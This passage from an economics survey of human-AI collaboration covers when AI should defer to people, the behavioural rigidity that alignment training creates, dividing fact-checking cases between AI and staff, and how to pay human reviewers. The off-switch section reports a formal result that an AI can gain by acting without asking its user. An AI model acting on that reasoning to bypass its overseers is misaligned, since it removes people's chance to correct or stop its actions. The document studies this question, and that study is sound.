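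### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that the human knows whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI can run a program that deletes some files. The user knows which operating system the computer has, and the AI knows whether the program is old or new. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program gives a payoff of zero.

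| User's operating system | Payoff from old program | Payoff from new program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the user cannot tell whether the program is old or new, so the user should approve only on version 2, for an average payoff of 1. The best policy is for the AI to run old programs without asking and ask only about new ones, which raises the average to 1.75. An AI can therefore have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational user even when they share the same aims.

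If the AI could tell the user which program it had, the user could make the right choice every time and the average would be 2. More generally, if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make all the decisions without any loss. When neither side does, Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can mean that the AI defers less often under the best policy. A better-informed supervisor therefore won't necessarily lead a company's AI to ask for approval more often.

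### Limits set by the vendor

Vendors try to fill the gaps in an AI system's objective by training it to follow general values such as safety and honesty, a process known as alignment. Park calls the recommendations that the system can still produce after this training its behavioural feasible set. An organisation that buys the system can influence which recommendations the system gives from this set, but cannot expand the set.

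Suppose a model recommends the cautious one of two options with probability p₀ when the question is neutral, where p₀ is above one half. Park assumes that context can move the model's answers only a limited distance from this starting point, measured by a standard formula for the difference between two probability distributions. To bring the model to the point where it recommends each option equally often, that distance must be at least

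−½ ln[4p₀(1 − p₀)].

This is 0.51 when p₀ is 90% and 1.61 when p₀ is 99%, so a strong default is much harder to reverse.

Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or halt production to find the source. Each model answered a neutral version 50 times, then answered versions that added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. Park counted a reversal when a model that had favoured the cautious option recommended the other one more than half the time under pressure.

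| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured caution | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The comparison between the two versions of Llama is the best evidence that training causes the rigidity, because both share the same underlying model. But the version without alignment had only a weak preference for caution initially, so a little pressure was enough to reverse it. The added pressure was also brief and general, so a model that resists it might still change its recommendation if given specific facts, such as a test showing that the contamination was harmless.

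Some rigidity in an AI's values is useful, because a food company, for instance, may want an AI that recommends halting production even when shareholders are impatient. Rigidity becomes a problem when the vendor's values conflict with a legitimate requirement. Park gives the example of an organisation that must by law allocate scarce medical resources by clinical criteria, but whose AI cannot endorse this because the vendor trained it against discrimination. The organisation can accept the limit, change vendors or take the AI out of the decision.

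Vendors also differ in where they set the limits. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, GPT reversed its recommendation in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. Neither reversed its recommendation in any dilemma about physical safety or honesty.

In a second experiment, Park asked both versions of Llama to rank the interests of five groups in eight business decisions. Before alignment, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. Afterwards, the figures were 28% and 42%. The overall weights were almost as unequal as before, so alignment mainly changed whose interests came first. These rankings show only the model's defaults, because Park did not tell it what the company's priorities were.

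Park recommends testing a model's flexibility before giving it authority, and again whenever the vendor updates it. A company could test the model on past decisions in which the company departed from the cautious option, adding the facts that led it to do so. If the model still does not recommend what the company chose, its reliability for that kind of case is close to zero, even if it performs well elsewhere, and a person should decide those cases.

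## Choosing which cases to automate

To divide cases well between its AI and its staff, an organisation needs to know how often people are right about each kind of case once they have seen the AI's prediction. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal and colleagues use this one measurement to choose which cases to automate and how much of the AI's prediction to show people in the others. They tested the method on fact-checking, the task of classifying statements as true or false.

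### The method

V(x) is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after learning that the AI gives it a probability x of being true. An AI that decides alone calls the statement true if x is above one half and false if x is below, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x).

1. Calibrate the AI. Group past cases with similar scores, and replace each score with the share of its group that turned out to be true.
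2. Estimate V(x). Show people the calibrated probabilities and record how often they are right at each one.
3. Automate the cases where max(x, 1 − x) exceeds V(x).
4. Check whether V is convex (its graph curves upwards). If it is, show people the exact probability in every case they still decide.

An organisation whose staff already see the AI's probabilities may be able to estimate V from its records. But it needs to know the correct answers, so a court or a lender again faces the selective labels problem.

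Suppose an AI gives one of three signals about each of 1,000 statements. The human accuracy figures below are estimates from the experiment, and the numbers of statements are illustrative.

| AI's signal | Average probability of being true | Statements | People right | AI right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely false | 24% | 130 | 73% | 76% | AI |
| Uncertain | 57% | 340 | 64% | 57% | People |
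| Likely true | 81% | 530 | 79% | 81% | AI |

People get 731 cases right if they decide every case, and the AI alone gets 722 right. If people decide only the uncertain group and the AI decides the rest, the total rises to 746.

By Good's theorem, people who used the AI's prediction correctly would be at least as accurate as automation, whose accuracy is max(x, 1 − x). Automation therefore improves accuracy only where people use the prediction badly, although it also saves their time.

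### Deciding what to show people

If V is convex, people do at least as well when they learn which of two probabilities applies as when they learn only the average. For example, suppose 42 of 100 statements each have a 24% probability of being true and the other 58 each have an 81% probability. People who see each statement's probability judge about 76 correctly. If they saw only the average, 57%, they would judge about 64 correctly.

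V may not be convex if people work much less when the AI is more certain. Suppose people who see a probability of 50% search hard and are right 80% of the time, while those who see 30% or 70% search less and are right 75% of the time. If half the cases are at 30% and half at 70%, the organisation does better to report only the average, 50%. Dell'Acqua's recruiter experiment would be evidence for a V of this shape if its small difference in accuracy is real.

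The method also works for aims other than accuracy. An organisation could define V(x) as the average payoff from people's decisions, or as the probability that they follow the AI. With the second aim, V was not convex in the fact-checking data, and under the best design people saw only whether the AI's probability was above or below about 52%. This agrees with Dreyfuss and Hoong's result for loan specialists who had no useful information beyond the AI's.

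### The key assumption

V(x) can predict the results of an untried policy, but only if people's accuracy depends on the probability that the AI's message implies and on nothing else about the message. Accuracy must not change with the wording or with the spread of the probabilities behind an average. For example, people must be as accurate when the AI reports 70% as when they know only that its estimate is equally likely to be 50% or 90%.

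The assumption holds for people who reason correctly and whose evidence is independent of the AI's given the truth, even if they vary their effort with x. Under the same independence condition, it also holds for people who follow the Grether rule with the wrong weights.

When a person's evidence overlaps with the AI's, the AI's average estimate may not determine how accurate the person will be. A person who knows exactly what the AI knows can only guess when the AI's estimate for a statement is 50%. But if the AI knows whether each statement in a group is true and reports only that half of them are, the average is again 50% and the person is always right.

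In the experiment, the correlation between people's unaided estimates and the AI's was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The correlation may be much higher when a radiologist and an AI examine the same X-ray, so a hospital should test the chosen policy before relying on it.

### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 participants from an online panel in the United States each assessed 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw calibrated probabilities from the language model GPT-4o. The model had no internet access in this experiment, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and reporting more accurate probabilities raised their chance of winning another $20.

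Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% the AI would have achieved alone. They did better than the AI when it was uncertain, reaching 62% accuracy when its probability was 50%. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. V was approximately convex, so the best policy was to automate the statements outside that range and show people the AI's probability for the rest.

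Agarwal and colleagues then registered five policies and tested them in September 2024 on 2,000 new participants. Each participant assessed eight statements under each policy. The times below are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show the AI's probability in the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
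| Automate confident cases, give no AI help in the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide every case and see one of three signals | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide every case without AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points and beat people with full AI assistance by 2.6, while using less than half as much of their time. Almost all of this gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. V is nearly flat between 33% and 69%, so showing people the AI's probability in the cases they kept added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. In the radiology experiment, too, radiologists should not see the AI's prediction in most of the cases worth giving them.

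When people had to decide every case, however, AI assistance raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, and three signals worked as well as exact probabilities. Separate cut-offs for stronger and weaker participants would have added at most half a point for any group.

The predictions were furthest off for people without AI help, who did 1.6 points better than expected. Statements that were easy for the AI were probably easier for people too, which violates the assumption slightly. Accuracy with full AI assistance was 1.2 points lower than in the first stage, perhaps because participants had more statements to assess and worked faster.

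Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how accurate software would be if it combined each person's estimate with the AI's in the best possible way. It would have been right 75.3% of the time, barely more than the best policy they tested. Asking people for advice and letting the AI decide would therefore have improved on that policy by almost nothing in this task, even if everyone had reported honestly.

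### Effort and overconfidence

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that showing people the AI's probability reduced their effort by 9% to 11%. When they saw it, participants consulted outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%, and clicked a search link for 37% instead of 42%. They also took about 8% less time.

People reduced their effort most when the AI was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. But the researchers estimate that the loss of effort made people's own evidence only 0.1 points less accurate overall. The loss was 2.7 points among statements that the AI rated as less than 25% likely to be true, most of which the best policy automates anyway.

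Overconfidence did more damage. Under the Grether rule, participants gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6. Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% probability of being true, and a participant finds evidence that is twice as common for false statements as for true ones. The correct probability is 67%, but a participant with those weights arrives at 50%.

The researchers estimate that correcting only participants' overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting only the weight they put on the AI would raise it by 0.1 points. Correcting both would raise it by 2.2 points. Even when participants rated a statement as definitely false, it was true 29% of the time.

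The radiologists, by contrast, mainly neglected the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse. The two experiments also used different tasks and AIs, so comparing them cannot confirm this explanation.

An organisation might try to offset these biases by exaggerating the AI's probabilities, for example by reporting 75% as 100%. Agarwal and colleagues predict that accuracy would be 74.7% if people never noticed, but would fall to 73.3% once they learned what the reports meant, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest reports.

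### Earlier methods for dividing the cases

Computer scientists had already developed ways to divide cases between people and algorithms. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), by Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, ranks cases by a triage score, assigns the first cases on the list to the algorithm and divides the available human effort equally among the rest. If doctors have time for 1,000 readings and the algorithm handles 600 of 1,000 scans, doctors can read each of the remaining 400 an average of 2.5 times.

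Research on learning to defer is about when a system should predict and when it should pass the case to an expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces this work to papers by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. Some methods train the predictor and the deferral rule together, while later "post-hoc" methods add a deferral rule to a model that is already trained.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that triage methods overlook how people's beliefs change with the cases they receive. Suppose the AI can automate only the statements it considers likely to be true, and people decide the rest without seeing its probabilities. The remaining statements are false more often than the full set, so people who know this will be more willing to call a statement false. V(x) predicts that they would judge 65.3% of these statements correctly. A triage method would predict 61.2%,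 because it uses their accuracy on the same statements from when they handled every case.

The experiment tested a similar prediction. Based on data from people without AI help, the triage approach would predict accuracies of 61% for the "likely false" group and 74% for the "likely true" group. With the three signals, participants reached 73% and 78%, close to the 73% and 79% that V(x) predicted.

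The older approach does account for the human time that automation frees, which V(x) leaves out. An organisation can spend that time on the remaining cases, which could make people more accurate than the estimated V suggests. Newer work on deferral also allows for limits on human time. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the cost of passing a case to an expert depends on how busy the experts already are, and the system gets feedback only on the cases it passes on. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) allows the expert's skill to change over time.

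### What happens when the AI improves

Since V(x) describes people, an organisation can combine it with a new AI's probabilities to predict the best division without running another experiment. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They used 5,000 of the statements and gave the model web access.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
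| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain from the best division over full automation | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

The gains differ slightly from the differences between the rows because of rounding.

People keep almost a seventh of the cases but add few correct answers, because most of those cases lie near 33% or 69%, where people are barely more accurate than the AI. With GPT-4o, an organisation would get one extra correct answer for about every 20 statements it gave to people. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it would get one for about every 35, which would take nearly half an hour of work at the participants' average of 47 seconds per statement. An organisation that pays for this time might reasonably automate everything.

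These are predictions, not results from people who worked with the newer model, and V could have changed in either direction. The original participants could search the web, but GPT-4o could not. If the AI has already searched, people may find only what it found, and their accuracy in uncertain cases could fall below the estimate. But people who learn that an AI is usually right may follow it more often, which would raise their accuracy where it is confident.

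GPT-5.6 Sol's true accuracy may be well above 86.4%, because the database contains errors. The researchers checked 20 cases in which the model disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### Rules that require a human decision

Having people decide every case was slightly more accurate than full automation with GPT-4o, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it would increase errors by a quarter, from 136 to 170 per 1,000 statements. The increase comes entirely from cases in which people wrongly depart from the AI's answer. A reviewer who approved every answer would avoid these errors, but *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London public-sector technology body LOTI, warns against review that is a "token gesture".

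Some arguments for such rules are about accuracy. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from denying care as medically unnecessary unless a qualified clinician makes the decision. *California clamps down on AI-based coverage denials*, from Becker's, reports that the law's sponsor argued that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's medical history. An insurer could test this claim about contextual information by estimating V(x) for its own reviewers.

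Other reasons for involving a human do not depend on whether the human or the AI is more accurate. The sponsor of a similar law in Arizona told Fox News that a denial should come from someone with an ethical duty to put patients first. UK data protection law has given people affected by significant automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the decision. A person may value a hearing, or want someone to be answerable for the outcome, even if the review is no more accurate than the AI. The accuracy figures show how much accuracy is lost by granting such a right, but not whether the right is worth that loss.

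A rule can protect these interests without requiring a human decision in every case. From January 2027, Georgia will let health insurers use AI in decisions about whether to authorise treatment, but a licensed provider must review and approve any denial, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Suppose an insurer's AI predicts with high confidence that 700 of 1,000 requests deserve approval and 100 deserve denial, but is uncertain about the other 200. If the insurer already sends those 200 to clinicians, Georgia's rule would add 100 reviews, while a rule covering every decision would add 800. If the fact-checking result carries over, the insurer should still show clinicians the AI's prediction, because people who decided every case were 3.5 points less accurate without it.

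The UK has moved away from requiring human involvement. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced a general ban on solely automated decisions, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system based on safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The Act defines these decisions as those with "no meaningful human involvement". The change took effect on 5 February 2026. On 31 March, the UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation on new guidance, and its draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

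Reviewing decisions only when people contest them could improve accuracy, because a complaint can be evidence that the decision was wrong. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 864 right. Half of the people with wrong decisions contest them, as do 5% of those with correct ones, and reviewers are right 80% of the time. About 111 reviews would correct 54 errors and introduce 9, raising the number of correct decisions to about 909. If only 5% of the people with wrong decisions contested them, the reviews would introduce slightly more errors than they corrected. The benefit therefore depends on whether people can recognise a wrong decision and have the means to challenge it.

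## Paying people to check an AI that is usually right

An organisation that has people review an AI's decisions, by choice or because the law requires it, can rarely see how carefully the reviewers work. It can pay them for good results instead, but those results become weaker evidence of careful checking as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI errors become rarer.

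Suppose an AI decides insurance claims and an employee can check each decision. A check costs the employee $1 in time and attention, and it finds and corrects 80% of the AI's errors. The company pays a bonus, R, for every decision that turns out to be correct. If the AI errs with probability p, and a check costs c and corrects a share q of the errors, then checking raises the probability of a correct decision by pq. The employee will check only if

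R ≥ c/(pq).

The bonus must be at least $12.50 when the AI errs in 10% of cases, and at least $1,250 when it errs in 0.1%. At the lower error rate, the company pays the bonus almost every time, because nearly all decisions are correct whether or not anyone checks them. Auditing a random tenth of the decisions doesn't lower the average payout, because the bonus on each audited decision must then be ten times as large.

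The employee receives far more than the $1 that a check costs because pay can't fall below zero. If the employee could put down a deposit of $1,250 per decision and lose it after an error, the company could get the same checking for an average of $1, but few employees could afford the deposit.

### When to drop the checker or keep a weaker AI

Suppose each error that gets through costs the company $10,000. The table shows the average cost per decision, including errors and pay.

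| AI's error rate | No checker | Checker paid for correct decisions | Checker, if the company could see effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $212 | $201 |
| 2.5% | $250 | $100 | $51 |
| 1.5% | $150 | $113 | $31 |
| 1% | $100 | $145 | $21 |
| 0.1% | $10 | $1,252 | $3 |

The company should drop the checker once the AI's error rate falls below about 1.25%, although it would keep one at every error rate in the table if it could observe the checker's effort. More generally, paying for correct decisions is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about c/(pq)², which is roughly $156 when the AI errs in 10% of cases, $15,600 at 1% and $1.6 million at 0.1%.

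A weaker AI can also be the better choice. Replacing an AI that errs in 2.5% of cases with one that errs in 1.5% raises the company's costs from $100 to $113, because the checker's extra pay exceeds the savings from fewer errors. An AI that errs in 0.1% of cases is better than either, but only if the company doesn't use a checker. Knowledge at Wharton lists three responses to the paradox: limiting or delaying the use of advanced AI, relying on AI alone and accepting some failures, and preferring a less reliable AI.

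Bastani and Cachon also conclude that organisations benefit when an AI's weaknesses are predictable. Suppose an AI errs in 1% of 1,000 cases. If the errors could be in any of the cases, paying for correct decisions costs about $125,000. If they all occur in 100 cases that the employee can recognise, the error rate among those cases is 10%. Paying for correct decisions in those cases alone costs about $1,225 and catches as many errors.

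Making checks easier also helps, as Cachon points out in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. Halving the cost of a check halves the bonus needed.

### The proof of incentive collapse

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the result to other ways of paying for accuracy. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs and people care only about their average pay, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. For any payment rule that rewards correct outputs, including rules with thresholds or random audits, they prove a weaker lower limit,

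μ⁻¹(C log(1/p)),

where μ(w) is the value that the person places on a payment of w, μ⁻¹ converts that value back into money, and C depends on the effort required. This limit also grows without bound as p approaches zero.

The second proof requires the same payment rule to work at every error rate. A company that knows the error rate can, in theory, avoid the collapse by rewarding long runs of correct decisions. If the AI errs in 0.1% of cases, the chance that 2,000 decisions are all correct is 67% if an employee checks them and 14% if the employee checks none. A bonus of about $3,740 for a perfect run would make checking worthwhile and cost an average of $1.25 per decision. But the company would have to find out whether all 2,000 decisions were correct, and a third of careful employees would get nothing.

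The theorem also doesn't cover a bonus for each AI error that an employee corrects, because that bonus depends on what the AI got wrong as well as on the final output. If the AI's error rate is 0.1%, the bonus would again be $1,250, but the company would pay it in only 0.08% of cases, for an average of $1 per decision. Employees would, however, wait an average of 1,250 decisions between payments, and those who dislike this uncertainty would want higher pay to accept it.

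### Planting known errors

The solution that Yin and colleagues propose is to plant errors so that employees find them more often. In a share ρ of cases, the company replaces the AI's output with one it knows to be wrong, and it pays a bonus, b, when the employee corrects it. Employees can't tell which cases these are, so they must check every case to earn the bonus. Checking is worthwhile if

b ≥ c/(ρq).

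If the company plants errors in 5% of cases, the bonus must be $25, which costs an average of $1 per case. The AI's own error rate, p, does not appear in the formula, so the bonus stays the same however good the AI becomes. When employees can vary their effort, e, they choose the level at which

ρμ(b)q′(e) = c′(e).

The left side is the expected benefit of slightly more effort, and the right side is its cost.

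Planting more errors motivates more effort, but each planted case takes up an employee's time without adding to the company's results. In one version of the model, where people label data for a fixed $1 per item and a bonus of $10, the best share of cases to plant is about 9%.

The planted errors must be realistic. A company can alter the AI's outputs, which is easy to do on a large scale, or reuse real mistakes that people have corrected, which are harder to recognise as planted. If employees see signs that lower their estimate of the probability that an ordinary case is planted from 5% to 4%, the bonus must rise from $25 to about $31. If they can identify every planted error before doing any work, they have no reason to check the other cases. When the correct answer is a number, the planted error must be large enough that a careful person would reject it, but not so large that it is obvious.

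The company also needs a penalty for false alarms. The model assumes that people never change a correct output, but an employee who handles yes-or-no decisions could reverse every one without reading it and collect every bonus. With the figures above, that would earn $1.25 per case. The company could remove this gain by also including cases in which it knows the AI is right, as 5% of the total, and deducting $25 for each one the employee reverses. The deductions would have to come out of other pay, such as a fixed wage. If the penalty were much larger than the bonus, employees would leave unchanged many decisions that they thought were probably wrong.

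Yin and colleagues tested planted errors in simulations where workers labeled data for statistical estimates and chose their effort as the model assumes. On survey data about Americans' approval of the presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 election, the method cost about 80% less than methods that paid for accuracy, for the same precision. On protein data, it cost about 70% less. It still did better on the survey data when the simulated workers made only 25% to 75% of the expected effort, or underestimated by a fifth how likely a case was to be planted. These results estimate how much a company could save if people respond to the bonus roughly as predicted, which the simulations don't test.

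### When careful work becomes less attractive

AI can raise the pay needed to motivate careful work even if careless work is no more likely to succeed than before. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes acceptable work much easier but excellent work only slightly easier.

Suppose a good report is worth 24 to a firm. Careful work always produces one, and careless work does so half the time. Before AI, careful work costs the worker 10 and careless work costs 4. If the firm pays only for good reports, the worker will be careful when half the wage is at least the 6 saved by being careless, so the wage must be 12. In general, it must be at least

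(c_H − c_L)/(1 − q),

where c_H and c_L are the costs of high and low effort and q is now the probability that low effort succeeds. Suppose AI lowers the costs to 9 and 1, and the worker could get a payoff of 1 elsewhere.

| | Careful work before AI | Careful work with AI | Careless work with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's cost of effort | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Wage | 12 | 16 | 2 |
| Firm's average profit | 12 | 8 | 10 |
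| Worker's payoff | 2 | 7 | 1 |

At the old wage of 12, a worker with AI would get 5 from careless work and only 3 from careful work. The firm responds to AI by paying for careless work, which leaves both the firm and the worker worse off than before. Fahn and colleagues call this a shift from good jobs to bad jobs. The firm would prefer to ban the AI but may be unable to stop workers from using chatbots.

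If the worker could get more than 3 elsewhere, the firm would keep the good job, because it would have to pay well even for careless work. The paper therefore suggests that better unemployment benefits could help preserve careful work. In its model of the whole labour market, lower profits from good jobs lead firms to advertise fewer vacancies. Workers then have worse alternatives, which makes bad jobs even more attractive to firms.

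### When people can't find the errors

Higher pay has little effect if people are bad at finding the AI's mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or let the AI do it, with or without checking the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. The employer has more at stake in whether the task succeeds than the worker does, so the worker may choose an option that is worse for the employer.

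The table uses the paper's illustrative payoffs. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time.

| Worker's cost of doing the task by hand | Ability to find AI errors | Worker's choice | Success rate | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | None | Do it by hand | 75% | 7.11 |
| 1.5 | None | Use AI without checking | 65% | 4.90 |
| 1.5 | High | Use AI and check | 81% | 8.68 |

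The workers in the first two rows are almost identical, but the second finds it slightly better to use the AI, and the value to the employer falls by almost a third. Huang and colleagues prove that workers switch abruptly between the options in this way. AI therefore raises the value of people who are good at checking and can lower the value of those who are not. Getting slightly better at checking can even reduce a worker's value, if it leads them to stop working by hand before they can catch enough errors.

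Rewarding workers for checking the AI leads more of them to check and reduces the number whose results get worse. But employers can only reward checking they can observe, and the benefit depends on the worker's ability.

To show how an employer could estimate the model, the researchers used data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays in each of two conditions, alone and with an AI. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, and took 32% less time with the AI. The AI alone was right in 36.8% of cases. According to the model, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. One clinician and 38 cases are too few to test the theory.

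### When people overestimate the AI

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among projects and wants to complete as many as possible successfully. The AI attempts each project, and the worker then reviews it for a time t. The probability of success is

1 − e^(−αs − t),

where s is the size of the AI and α measures how much size helps with this kind of task. The worker knows s but may be wrong about α.

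Suppose the worker has 100 units of time, setting up each project takes one unit, and the AI alone would succeed 30% of the time.

| AI success rate the worker expects | Review time per project | Projects attempted | Share successful | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 1.15 | 47 | 68% | 32 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 50 | 74% | 37 |
| 30% (correct) | 0.60 | 63 | 62% | 38 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 | 30% | 30 |

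A worker who overestimates the AI stops reviewing its work and completes fewer projects than they would without it. Qi and Wang prove that a larger AI always helps workers who judge it correctly or underestimate it. If workers overestimate the AI enough, making it larger can reduce output over some range of sizes. Output recovers once the AI is good enough to need little review.

The firm also pays for the AI on every project, so it wants fewer projects and more review than the worker does. Workers who slightly underestimate the AI may therefore earn the firm more than those who judge it correctly. Charging workers part of the AI's cost would also make them review more, but they will stop using the AI if the charge is too high.

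When staff miss an AI's errors, the firm should therefore find out why before it raises their pay. A larger bonus could persuade someone to check if they had decided it was not worth the effort. Someone who can't recognise the errors needs training, and someone who believes there are none needs accurate information about the AI.

### An experiment with bonuses for independent work

*When Thinking Pays Off* tests whether a bonus can stop people from accepting an AI's answer just to save effort. In its model, the right bonus for a correct independent answer is

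θ = λ/P_H,

where λ is the cost of the effort and P_H is the probability that the person will be right. If effort costs 0.3 and the person is right 90% of the time, a bonus of 0.33 exactly offsets the effort. The person then works the problem out only when their own answer is more likely to be right than the AI's.

The researchers recruited 180 people online and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose one themselves. People were better than the AI on ten of the images, worse on ten and about equally good on the other ten. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three payment schemes, each with a maximum of £1.80:

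- No bonus: 6p for each correct answer.
- Bonus on every image: 3p for each correct answer, plus 3p if the participant had chosen it independently.
- Targeted bonus: 3p for each correct answer, plus 6p for a correct independent answer when the AI had low confidence.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
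| Accuracy where people were better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI was better than people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people less likely to accept the AI's answer, but the evidence that they affected accuracy is much weaker. The targeted bonus improved overall accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations, and accuracy on the images where people were better by 0.25. The paper reports the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but with 60 people in each group, differences that small could easily be chance.

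The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased the mental effort they reported. Multiplying average accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16 without a bonus and 17 with a bonus on every image. A company that needs as many correct answers as possible in a fixed time might therefore not want the targeted bonus.

The experiment did not vary the AI's reliability, so it can't show whether bonuses must rise as AI improves. Dell'Acqua's recruiter experiment comes closer to testing that prediction, because everyone could earn the same bonus for accuracy and recruiters worked faster with the better of two imperfect AIs.

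Some participants in the image experiment also exploited the bonus by choosing to answer independently and then giving the AI's answer. Independent answers matched the AI's 17% of the time without a bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 45% with a bonus on every image. Some participants whose answers matched may have reached them on their own, but others said they had copied the AI for the money. A bonus for correcting planted errors would not reward copying, because the AI's answer would be wrong.

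## Whether judgment stays with humans as AI learns preferences

Paying people to check an AI's decisions makes sense only while they contribute something the AI lacks. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that this contribution is judgment. The University of Toronto's *AI advances to put greater value on human judgment* (2017) reports their prediction that people would specialise in weighing costs and benefits, "especially in the near term". The summary of a later interview, Euchner and Agrawal's *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes the stronger claim that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs.

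The later claim is much stronger. People can specialise in judgment even if AI is better at it, provided they have a comparative advantage.

### Comparative and absolute advantage

Someone has an absolute advantage in a task if they can do more of it in an hour than others. They have a comparative advantage if they give up less other work to do it than others would. Suppose every flagged payment at a bank needs one prediction and one judgment.

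| | Predictions per hour | Judgments per hour | Predictions given up for each judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| AI | 900 | 100 | 9 |

The AI has an absolute advantage in both tasks, but the analyst has a comparative advantage in judgment. Working separately for an hour, the AI completes 90 payments and the analyst 10. If the analyst makes only judgments and the AI does everything else, they complete 108 instead of 100. The AI still makes 88 of the 108 judgments, so machines can do most of the judging even when humans have a comparative advantage in it.

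Agrawal and colleagues note that economists expected investment in machines to make workers more productive mainly because people had a comparative advantage in mental tasks. But the value of that advantage depends on how scarce the AI's time is. The analyst's 20 judgments take an hour and save the AI 12 minutes. If the bank can rent another hour of the AI for $5, the analyst's hour is worth $1.

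Comparative advantage also does not determine who should have decision authority. Suppose the AI's judgments are right 95% of the time and the analyst's 90%. Giving the analyst 20 judgments adds one error an hour but lets the bank process 18 more payments, which may be worthwhile. But if both have already judged the same payment and they disagree, dividing the work can no longer save time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the AI is right in 68% of these disagreements, so the bank should follow it.

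Conversely, Agrawal and colleagues showed that when attention is limited, the AI may have real authority over cases that a person would judge better.

### How a machine can learn judgment

In the original model, people find out payoffs by thinking. *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) describes a decision-maker who instead learns them from experience, with an AI's help.

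Suppose an odd payment has one of two equally common explanations. Blocking it is worth 60. Approving it is worth either 100 or 0, depending on the explanation, and the bank does not know which explanations justify approval. If an AI identifies the explanation, the bank can approve one payment of each kind to see the result. Each test is worth 50 on average instead of 60, so the two tests lose an average of 20 in total. After that, the bank knows the better action for each explanation and expects an average of 80 per payment. Without the AI, a bank that saw one approval succeed and another fail could not tell why.

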